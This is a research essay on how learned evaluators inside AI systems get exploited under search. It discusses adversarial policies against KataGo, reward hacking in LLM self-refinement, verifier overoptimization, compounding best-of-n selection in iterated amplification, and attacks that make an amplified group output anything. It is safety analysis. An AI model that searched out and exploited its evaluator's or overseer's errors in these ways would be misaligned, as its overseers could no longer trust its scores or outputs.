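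The jump from 1 to 63 per cent is consistent with both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's positions. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if errors survive any practical amount of training and the system's own search reaches them. Christiano's reply holds only if training continues with the same search effort and kinds of questions as in actual use, each round of correction leaves fewer errors to find, and people can recover from any failure that occurs before it is corrected. With 1,000 candidates and fresh answers from the overseer, training would quickly expose a 63 per cent leak. It would do little about a leak of one in a million, which matters only if a single bad answer can do irreparable harm.

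### Go programs and opponents who play strangely

Go programs provide the best-measured case of a strong learned evaluator that fails on unusual inputs. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program in 2022, has a network with one output that estimates the chance of winning and another that suggests moves. The move output is trained to imitate the results of the program's own search. The evaluator is part of the network, but the search that uses it is ordinary code outside the network.

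In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It loses to human amateurs, so its success comes from one specific weakness in KataGo. For most of the game, and often until one move before the capture, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. A member of the team learned the strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help, even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

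KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions and tried defences of their own. Researchers trained or retrained each attack in the table for the version it targets.

| KataGo version | Training against the attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
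|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Attack positions in self-play | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Attack positions in self-play | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | More of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | More of the same | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' own | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

More search helped KataGo but did harm in the running example. A Go search follows the exact rules of the game, so looking further ahead sometimes reaches the capture, where the evaluator's estimate is right. Scoring more candidate reports with the same evaluator doesn't correct its errors in this way. Even in Go the remedy is slow, since searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

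The results of training against the attack support part of what each man said. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and the original attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version at a low level of search. In the nine-round experiment, each new defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. But a newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games against the final defender at 512 positions per move, using less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the same ring, with differences that people find trivial, so the network had learned to counter the examples it met but not the general rule.

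That attacker's success rate fell to 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096 positions, so the defence had some effect. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. The bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Christiano's plan also depends on finding a model's worst inputs before they turn up in use. His prediction was about a network with enough capacity and data, which the networks in these experiments may not have had.

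The attackers were trained solely to make KataGo lose, which is a harsher test than most questions an imitator will receive. But a lost game of Go does no harm and provides new training data, so these experiments are weak evidence about irreversible failures.

Planning with learned models gives Christiano's reply more support. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) note that designers train such a model to predict the next state but then use it to plan a sequence of actions. They generated extra training data to narrow that gap. On object-moving and navigation tasks, their planner then matched or beat a standard search method in a tenth of the time. In their system, the learned model predicts results and a separate program does the planning. Bakshi and Bose had similar success with their robots when they collected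 labels on the planner's own behaviour.

### Language models searching with a learned verifier

Language models make it easy to change the search effort without changing any weights. In a common method, ordinary code runs a beam search over whole solution steps, and a learned verifier, usually a separate network, scores each step.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared such a verifier with the model's own confidence in the text, a score that needs no second network. With a beam width of k, the program generates k² candidate steps and keeps k. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. The figures are the percentage of questions they answered correctly.

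| Model | Own confidence, width 1 | Own confidence, width 4 | Separate verifier, width 1 | Separate verifier, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

At width 1 there is no selection. Wider search guided by the model's own confidence never helped noticeably and lowered two of the three scores. The evaluator was inside the network that wrote the text, in that the network's word probabilities supplied the confidence score, but the selection happened outside it. The researchers examined 25 questions that one model answered correctly without search but wrongly with it, and the wrong solution consistently had the higher confidence score.

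Their explanation is a version of the optimizer's curse. Suppose one of n candidates is right, its true worth exceeds that of the others by Δ, and every score has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest of the wrong scores then exceeds their average by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). It overtakes the right candidate's expected score when n is greater than

1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²),

which is about 8 if Δ is twice σ and about 91 if it is three times σ. A slightly better evaluator can therefore support a much wider search. But this can't fully explain why accuracy fell. With equal noise on every candidate, taking the top score is still at least as good as picking one of the same candidates at random. For search to do worse than no search, the errors must favour wrong answers, as they would if the model were more confident about fluent but mistaken steps.

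The effect of search effort can also depend on how familiar the inputs are. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) used a verifier trained on mathematics problems closely related to one of their test sets. On that set, a search that kept the highest-scoring steps answered 77.4 per cent correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent for a single attempt. On school science questions, the same search lowered accuracy from 56.0 to 44.8 per cent. When they varied the search width on 100 questions from each set, wider search stayed competitive on the familiar mathematics, but it began to do worse at a width of about three on the science questions and about five on harder, less familiar mathematics.

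Using the scores more gently gave better results. The program proposes one step at a time and accepts it with a probability that rises with its scores. It generates several full solutions this way and takes the most common answer. This method remained more stable as search effort grew and reached 70.3 per cent on the science questions. As with quantilizers, some of the protection comes from staying close to what the proposer would produce on its own.

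Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar pattern when they measured the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On the hardest problems, guided search with a verifier trained on problems of that level beat repeated sampling by 7 percentage points with one solution, but lost by 24 points with 32 solutions. With a verifier trained only on easier problems, guided search won by 1 point with one solution and lost by 33 points with 32. Part of this loss comes from a lack of variety among the solutions, which would matter less for an imitator that gives only one answer.

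*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses a well-known pattern in best-of-n selection, where answer quality rises and then falls as n grows. It attributes the pattern to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. With a penalty on unfamiliar answers, quality kept improving as n grew.

### Revising an essay against one's own judgement

In these searches, the program chose among candidates. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model revise a single text repeatedly. They ran two copies of the model separately, with the same weights but different instructions. One copy, the author, edited a college application essay, and the other, the judge, scored it from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. They repeated this five times for each of 23 essays, with four arrangements of what the two copies could see. Three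 people then scored each version without seeing the others.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The judge and the humans agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. With the more capable GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now several generations old.

The evidence that the author learned to write essays that fooled its twin, the judge, is mixed. A third copy of GPT-3.5 that was given only one essay at a time produced scores close to the human ones, so the finished essays alone did not fool the evaluator. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was also clear only when author and judge had the same number of earlier rounds, and it was not statistically significant when the numbers differed. The shared history seems to have been essential,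 perhaps because it led both copies to misread the scoring instructions in the same way. For a planning module, this suggests that an evaluator's errors can depend on what else is active in the network at the time, so testing it on isolated candidates may miss them.

### An agent left with an internalized reward

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied what happens when the overseer stops giving corrections but optimization continues. They used a simulated learner on a grid of 25 squares. A caregiver rewarded it for reaching a green square, and every step forward carried a small penalty. After the caregiver left at 6,000 episodes, an ordinary learner had only the penalties to learn from and soon stopped going to the green square.

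Another learner had a second network that had learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplied them in her absence. This learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After a childhood on grids with only one obstacle, it also adapted to grids with five, where it did almost as well as a learner with the true rewards.

Training the reward network on a twelfth of the data changed the outcome. After the caregiver left, the reward the learner gave itself went up while the number of squares it reached went down. In one case it learned to walk in loops that the reward network wrongly scored as valuable. Much as in the robot experiments, continued optimization was harmful only when the evaluator was poorly trained.

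The evaluator here was part of the agent but separate from the network that chose the moves. It influenced the moves by retraining that network rather than by selecting among candidate moves during play. An imitator with frozen weights cannot drift in this way, although a harder search can still exploit the errors it already has.

### A test for leakage

None of these experiments measured leakage in the full sense, with a proposer, evaluator and selector all inside a network that had learned to imitate an overseer. The running example suggests how someone could test for it, by changing the search effort and nothing else:

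1. Locate the evaluator inside the imitator and choose a fixed set of questions.
2. For each question, list answers that the evaluator scores highly but the overseer rejects after careful examination.
3. Run the imitator at its training effort and at several higher levels.
4. At each level, measure the loss on fresh answers from the overseer and the probability of the listed answers.

The questions stay the same, so any rise in the loss is a rise in excess imitation loss. If the module's objective leaks, the loss and the probability of the listed answers should rise together, and the listed answers should gain more probability than wrong answers that the evaluator scores low.

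The overseer's careful examination matters because a harder search can also find better answers than she would usually give. For example, when the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, a wider search raises the answers' true value along with their score. These better answers also shift from her usual ones towards answers the evaluator scores highly, but she would welcome most of them.

Testing two levels of search effort is not enough to show how quality changes with effort. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways true quality can respond to stronger selection: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In the running example, quality appears to improve slightly between ten and 100 candidates, even though severely overrated answers become almost ten times as common. Detecting rare leaks also requires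 many questions, since a test with 1,000 answers can easily miss a leak that occurs once in 1,000.

### Other causes of the same pattern

A network may simply work badly when it runs longer than it did in training. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes language models trained with at most four passes through their layers. Their performance generally peaked at about four passes and was lower at six to eight. Nobody has identified an evaluator in these models that the extra passes could exploit. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) also finds that extra computation can help frozen networks only within a limited range beyond their training depth. Researchers often call the later decline "overthinking", but it does not always occur. The model in *dLoop* (2026), trained with up to three extra loops, kept its accuracy at four and five.

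Overthinking should raise the loss without specifically favouring the answers on the list. A readout that incorrectly decodes the unusually high scores from a wide search should have the same effect, because its output need not follow the module's choice.

A selector that sharpens accurate probabilities is harder to rule out. If the evaluator estimates how likely the overseer is to give each answer, more search shifts the outputs towards her most common answers even when every estimate is right, as with the biased coin. Testing on questions she always answers the same way removes this possibility, because her most common answer is then the only one she gives.

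The extra computation might also favour the listed answers for a reason unrelated to the evaluator's score. A rule elsewhere in the network, learned from the same data, could favour free pawns as the evaluator does. To check this, a researcher can lower the score of one listed answer by editing the network's internal activity, as others have done with routes in Sokoban. If the module is leaking, that answer should become less common, and the edit should prevent many more bad answers at high search effort than at low effort. If the answer stays as common, the evaluator's score did not produce it.

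## When the overseer itself searches

The test for leakage uses the overseer's careful judgement as its standard, but her everyday answers may not meet it. In iterated amplification, the engineer with the design document can have the current model write ten draft reports and score each one, then hand in the highest-scoring one. Her search finds overrated drafts for the same reasons a planning module does, and those drafts become training data for the next model.

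### An accurate copy of a bad choice

Suppose the chess teacher starts to search with a helper model, and the model overrates the pawn capture that loses the queen. If she trusts the model and takes the pawn, an imitator that also takes it is copying her faithfully, so its tilt L is zero.

The imitation loss penalizes an imitator that does better than the overseer. In the running example, where one candidate in 1,000 is severely overrated, an overseer who keeps the highest-scoring of ten candidates gives a severely overrated answer 1.0 per cent of the time. An imitator that gave such answers 0.1 per cent of the time, and otherwise imitated the overseer perfectly, would have an excess loss of 0.014 nats. Training would raise this rate to 1 per cent.

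Someone who reads only the imitator's answers may be unable to tell copying from leakage. For example, an imitator that copies this overseer exactly gives severely overrated answers 1 per cent of the time. So does an imitator whose overseer never gives such answers but whose own planning module picks the best of ten. The first has an excess loss of 0 and the second has an excess loss of 0.01 nats, but the training loss alone doesn't reveal this difference.

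Fresh answers from the overseer would settle the matter, but it would take about 300 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a bad one. Even on a question where the imitator has just given a bad answer, an overseer who keeps the best of ten answers gives a bad one only about once in 100 tries.

Looking inside the network can't replace this comparison. The imitator may reproduce the overseer's bad answers by running a planning module whose evaluator makes the same errors as her helper. In that case, lowering a bad answer's score inside the network would make that answer rarer, just as it would if the module's objective were leaking. Shared errors are quite likely, since the helper is an earlier model trained on much the same data.

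Leaked answers can also become part of the behaviour that later imitators are trained to copy. Suppose the first imitator gives severely overrated answers 0.1 per cent of the time, although its overseer never does. In the next round, the overseer draws her candidates from this imitator and scores them with a helper that overrates the same answers, so she sometimes chooses them herself. These answers added an error of 0.001 nats to the loss in the first round, but from the second round on they count as correct.

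*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates how likely a main AI system is to exploit the helper models used in its training. It rates ordinary imitation learning low on incentive to exploit a helper and medium on ability. For imitative amplification, it raises the ability rating to high. The amplified overseer's search would explain the higher rating, because it can find a helper's errors even if nothing in the system has an incentive to look for them.

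### Christiano and Wei Dai on searching for high scores

If imitation can pass on the results of a search, its advantage over training a model directly for high scores is less clear. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, a critic of his approach, discussed this online.

Christiano had already argued against relying on exact imitation. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he imagines a person who stacks blocks successfully 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but no demonstration shows this. Christiano's fallback was maximization, such as training the robot to earn a high score from someone who rates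 how well it reproduces the intended behaviour.

Such training searches for whatever the rater scores highly, so it may find flaws in the rater. Christiano acknowledged this danger and suggested keeping the trained model close to an attempted imitation, much as a quantilizer stays close to a trusted distribution. He thought this might help but would be tricky. His larger point was that the flaws need fixing anyway, because trying many actions and keeping the highest-scoring one works so well that a competitive system must be able to do it after training. Iterated amplification also optimizes, because it amplifies the optimizing that people do when they solve problems, so an insecure evaluator would cause trouble there too.

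Wei Dai replied that a search by the overseer is less dangerous than one by reinforcement learning. An overseer who decides to search knows the situation, so she can choose how many candidates to test and avoid generating those likely to trigger a flaw in the evaluator. Reinforcement learning searches without that knowledge, under safety limits that a designer had to set in advance for every situation.

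This flexibility helps in the running example, where average true worth peaks at about 45 candidates. An overseer who suspected the flaw could stop there, while training for the highest score would continue past that point. Christiano's argument is stronger for flaws that nobody knows about, since the overseer can't adjust her search to account for them.

### Security amplification

Wei Dai asked how Christiano intended to fix the evaluator's flaws. Christiano mostly hoped to use security amplification, which combines many copies of an agent into a group that is harder to fool than any single copy.

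*Universality and security amplification* starts from the difference between random and systematic failures. If each copy of a person goes wrong at random on one day in a million, a large group can outvote the faulty copy, but a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade them all. Christiano calls such an input an attack. A candidate that an evaluator overrates is much like an attack, since asking the same evaluator ten times doesn't help.

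His remedy is to break every question into simpler pieces, so that no copy sees the whole input. Suppose a draft report leaves out the pump failure but reads so well that a single evaluator overrates it. In a group, one copy could list the components in the design, others could work out what happens when each component stops, and others could check whether the draft mentions it. With the work divided this way, the draft's polish has little chance to sway any of them.

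Christiano makes the hope more precise with a measure of complexity. He imagines a process that samples question Q with probability μ(Q). The complexity of Q is −log μ(Q), which reflects how long someone would have to sample before coming across it. If every question above some low level of complexity splits into simpler ones, and every question below that level is harmless, then the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on one person. Building groups out of groups would make attacks even harder to find, until nobody could find any.

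Half the time, his random process picks a question and then one of its subquestions. Subquestions that arise in many contexts are therefore likely, which makes them simple. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, the argument works only if each subquestion drops about five bits of information about the original question.

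He also considered how to test the simplest questions. One person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year. He thought ten people, making some deliberate effort to find attacks, could feasibly check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe relying on there being no attack among that many questions, but unsafe if there were 10³⁰.

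With this method, a group in which nobody sees a whole sentence will translate badly, because a person who has learned French from examples can't explain most of what he knows. Christiano accepted this loss, provided the group could still learn to use outside expertise. He later concluded that meta-execution, his particular procedure for splitting questions, could not work by itself, though he still thought the basic approach plausible.

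In 2018 he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his overall approach was doomed. One winning comment on *Prize for probable problems*, by Eric Langlois, argued that a group able to answer general questions could probably be made to run any computation, given a suitable input. An attacker could write an input that works like a program and makes the group produce any output the attacker wants, without any member reading anything suspicious. Showing each member less might make such inputs harder to notice. Langlois also warned that amplification easily turns into search, because a person naturally asks what an action would lead to and how good that outcome is, then repeats the questions for the next action. This fails if the person misjudges some outcomes.

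Christiano also acknowledged that security amplification followed by distillation removes only the vulnerabilities that came from the human. It leaves those introduced by the learning process and those that exist because the model can't represent or learn a secure way of behaving. Leakage is one of the vulnerabilities that remain, since a planning module's evaluator gets its errors from training. Wei Dai worried that people would make mistakes when splitting tasks, as they do when programming.

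### Why a limited search doesn't stay limited

*Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) compares two ways to train the next model. The first samples answers, has the amplified overseer rate each one, and trains the model to give the highest-rated one. The second uses reinforcement learning to make each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its rating. With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, the model trained by either method gives the single answer that the overseer rates highest.

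This puzzled Wei Dai, who did not see why anyone would want the imitator to find the highest-rated answer of all. If the overseer compares only a few candidates because she considers a wider search unsafe, her imitator should show the same restraint. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, agreed that the first method did not sound like imitation. He suggested that real imitation would mean running the overseer many times and training on the answers she gives.

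William_S replied that he meant an overseer who is free to do anything, including search through every possible answer. Designers could tell her to search less, but someone would first have to work out what a safe limited search is, and the system might lose some of its ability.

Shah's version does preserve her restraint, but only within one round of training. Let F(s) be the probability that one of the current model's answers scores s or less. The best of n independent answers scores s or less only if all n of them do, which has probability F(s)ⁿ. A perfect imitator of this choice gives answers with the same distribution. If the overseer then takes the best of n answers from that imitator, using the same evaluator, the probability becomes

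(F(s)ⁿ)ⁿ = F(s)^(n²).

Two rounds of choosing the best of n answers select as strongly as one choice of the best of n², and M rounds select as strongly as one choice of the best of nᴹ. With n = 10, three rounds are equivalent to a single choice among 1,000 answers, although no overseer compares more than ten at once.

| Rounds of best-of-ten and perfect imitation | Equivalent single search | Severely overrated answers | Average true worth |
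|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 9.5% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.995% | −5.0 |

The excess imitation loss is zero in every row. While bad answers are rare, each round multiplies their rate by about ten. An overseer who stops at 45 candidates, where true worth peaks, gets 4.4 per cent bad answers in the first round and 87 per cent in the second, because her two searches together amount to one choice among 2,025 candidates. The advantage Wei Dai attributes to a well-fitted search therefore lasts only if the overseer also accounts for all the selection in earlier rounds.

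In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this growth deliberately. They train a language model to imitate the best of a few of its own answers, as scored by a reward model, then repeat the process with the improved model. They compare their method to iterated amplification. On a summarization task, the reward levelled off when they imitated a fixed best of 4, 8 or 16 answers, but kept rising when they repeatedly imitated the best of 2 or 4. Because the reward model produces this score, the rise can't show whether the summaries improved or the reward model overrated them more. Sessa and colleagues warn that imitating the best of too many answers eventually exploits the reward model. The method also improved results on several benchmarks for Gemma, Google's family of open models, so some repetition can help, as the first two rounds do in the table.

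In related work on image and text generators, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proved that a model repeatedly retrained on selected samples of its own output moves towards maximum reward, while the variation in reward among its outputs disappears.

### What breaks the growth

The n² result requires the same evaluator, with the same errors, in every round. If the errors were independent between rounds, an answer that won one round by luck would have no advantage in the next.

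A one-time improvement to the evaluator only delays the problem. Suppose someone corrects the scores of nine in ten kinds of severely overrated answer. Answers of the remaining kinds start at one in 10,000 and reach 9.5 per cent after three rounds and 63 per cent after four, so the delay is one round. If the overseer instead corrects nine tenths of the remaining errors before each new round, this cancels the tenfold growth and the rate stays at about 0.1 per cent.

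Wei Dai pointed out that long training would sooner or later sample an answer that exploits the overseer. William_S agreed, and thought that imitation and reinforcement learning share the problem. He hoped the overseer could address it by examining each new answer with more computation as the number of samples grows. This would work if, for every misleading answer, some finite level of scrutiny would expose it, and if the overseer reaches that level before the answer is sampled. He also suggested rejecting many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He described both ideas as still to be worked out.

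The evaluator has to be corrected before bad answers almost entirely replace good ones. If a perfect evaluator replaces the faulty one after two rounds, when 9.5 per cent of answers are severely overrated, the next overseer gives a bad answer only if all ten of her candidates are bad, which happens less than once in ten billion tries. Replacing the evaluator after three rounds leaves 1.0 per cent of answers bad. Replacing it after four leaves 99.95 per cent bad, because the overseer hardly ever has a good candidate to choose.

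Designers can also mix answers from the original model into each round's training data. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) found that repeated training on selected output can be unstable when the reward contains small errors, and that mixing in a fixed reference distribution at every round can make it stable. In the running example, the share of original data has to be large. If half the data comes from the original model, bad answers still climb to about half of the total. With 95 per cent original data, they settle at 0.2 per cent, but the imitator then benefits very little from the search.

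### AlphaZero's training loop

Games provide a kind of correction that a report on a design document lacks. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its network has one output that gives each move a probability and another that predicts the result. As *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* explains, AlphaZero's tree search favours moves with a high estimated value and adds a bonus for rarely tried moves to which the network gives a high probability.

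After the game, training lowers

−Σ π(a) log p(a) + (v − z)²,

along with a small penalty on large weights. Here π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, p(a) is the network's probability for that move, v is its predicted result, and z is how the game actually ended. The first term is an imitation loss with the search as overseer. If the search prefers a bad move, this term teaches the network to prefer it too. The second term corrects the evaluator. If the program captures bait and loses, the score of such positions falls, and the next search is less likely to make the capture.

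Christiano had used AlphaZero as a model for amplification. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* noted that AlphaZero's counterpart to the human is a fixed calculation of who won, which has access to the whole board and is never wrong. He asked how much of AlphaZero's stable progress depends on that reliability, and suggested weakening the calculation to see whether the program starts to behave strangely.

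Even perfect results correct errors only in positions that the program reaches. In self-play, both sides also use the same evaluator, so if neither notices how to trap the queen, the player who takes the pawn may win despite the mistake. The ring attack on KataGo exploited an error that remained after training on correctly scored games.

### A preference added only to the search

*When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a bias in the search ends up in the network. AlphaZero-style networks learned Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, on a 9-by-9 board and Go on a full board. During self-play, a hand-written rule favoured urgent tactical moves, such as blocking a line of four or rescuing stones from capture. The rule acted only on the first move of each search, and it was not an input to the network or part of the loss.

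One version of the rule raised the weight of urgent moves, and another restricted the search to them. After 40 rounds of training, the researchers turned the rule off and measured how often the program made a defensive move that the position required. The program still searched during this test, with 32 simulations per move.

| Rule during training | Rule during the test | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
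| None | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight | Off | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Restriction | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| None | Restriction | 100% | 99.4% |
| Restriction | Restriction | 100% | 99.6% |

By imitating the search, the network had therefore learned part of the search's preference. In Go, the probability that the network itself gave to correct tactical moves rose from 0.3 to 24 per cent. In Gomoku it rose only from 2.5 to 3.4 per cent, but that was enough to change which move ranked first. The network learned the preference about as well from extra weight as from a hard restriction.

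In a separate test with one Gomoku network per training method, the restriction improved defence by 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of position but only 1.3 points on new ones, so what the networks learned from it barely generalised. The networks were also weak players, and in Go they trained on only about 1,300 games. The restriction helped here, but apart from the results of games, nothing in the loss distinguishes a helpful preference from a harmful one. Li and colleagues also can't say how much the networks learned from the search's choices and how much from the different positions those choices led to.

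The new habit counts as faithful copying under the definitions used here, because the search that acted as overseer already had the preference. The habit's failure on new positions does depart from the overseer, but it moves away from what the rule favoured.

### Imitating a search written out in full

Such departures are easier to trace when the imitator writes down its search. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers trained on mazes and Sokoban puzzles that the A\* algorithm had solved. A\* repeatedly examines the position with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. In a maze, the estimate is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. An evaluator's errors aren't always dangerous if the search allows for them, and here the estimate is often wrong but never exceeds the true distance, so A\* is guaranteed to find a shortest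 route.

The training text listed every position A* added or examined, with both costs, followed by the solution. Including the search had the largest effect. With little data, networks that learned to write out the search did much better than networks trained on solutions alone, although their texts were at least ten times as long. On over 90 per cent of test mazes, they reproduced a search thousands of symbols long without a mistake.

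The researchers then tried to improve on the overseer. For each Sokoban puzzle in the training set, the network generated 32 searches. If the shortest led to an optimal solution and was shorter than the existing example, it replaced that example, and the network trained on the new set. After three rounds, the network, called Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7 per cent of test puzzles, up from 90.8 per cent. Its searches were 26.8 per cent shorter than those of A*.

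This is repeated best-of-n selection, but with exact checks instead of an evaluator that can overrate outputs. A program counted the length of each search and checked that the solution was optimal, so the shortcuts that survived worked on the training puzzles. There were only 200 test puzzles, and the written searches can grow exponentially with the length of the solution. No such check exists for most open questions, such as the risks in a design.

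Small language models can also copy a search order quite well. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained on written searches were nearly as efficient as the original algorithm on the problems they solved. Their main weakness was accuracy. The algorithms always reached a correct answer, so the errors came from the models. The results also suggest that the estimate guiding A* is hard to learn when there are many possibilities to search.

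### When the steps disappear into the weights

Distillation usually requires more than this, because the new model should answer without writing out the overseer's work. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi et al., 2026) defines internalization as changing a network's weights so that it gives the same outputs as a slower procedure, and gives AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as one example.

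The experiments used simple tasks, such as adding as many as 25 numbers modulo 7. The networks first learned to write the running total after every number. Training then removed these totals one at a time until only the final answer remained. Networks trained only on final answers from the start failed, but this gradual method often succeeded, sometimes with a single-layer network.

A single-layer network can't perform 25 additions one after another, so it must have learned a parallel shortcut. At a fixed size, wider networks also did better than deeper ones. An imitator of a searching overseer might likewise learn her answers without learning to search. It could then repeat her overrated answers without containing an evaluator, so extra computation after training would not make it exploit one.

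The shortcuts were less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. When Tsilivis and colleagues changed how they drew the numbers, networks that wrote out their steps remained accurate, but performance fell as training removed more of the written steps. They proved that one simplified network can internalize the steps exactly on every input. They think real networks do worse mainly because they also have to learn the basic operation, which the simplified network had built in.
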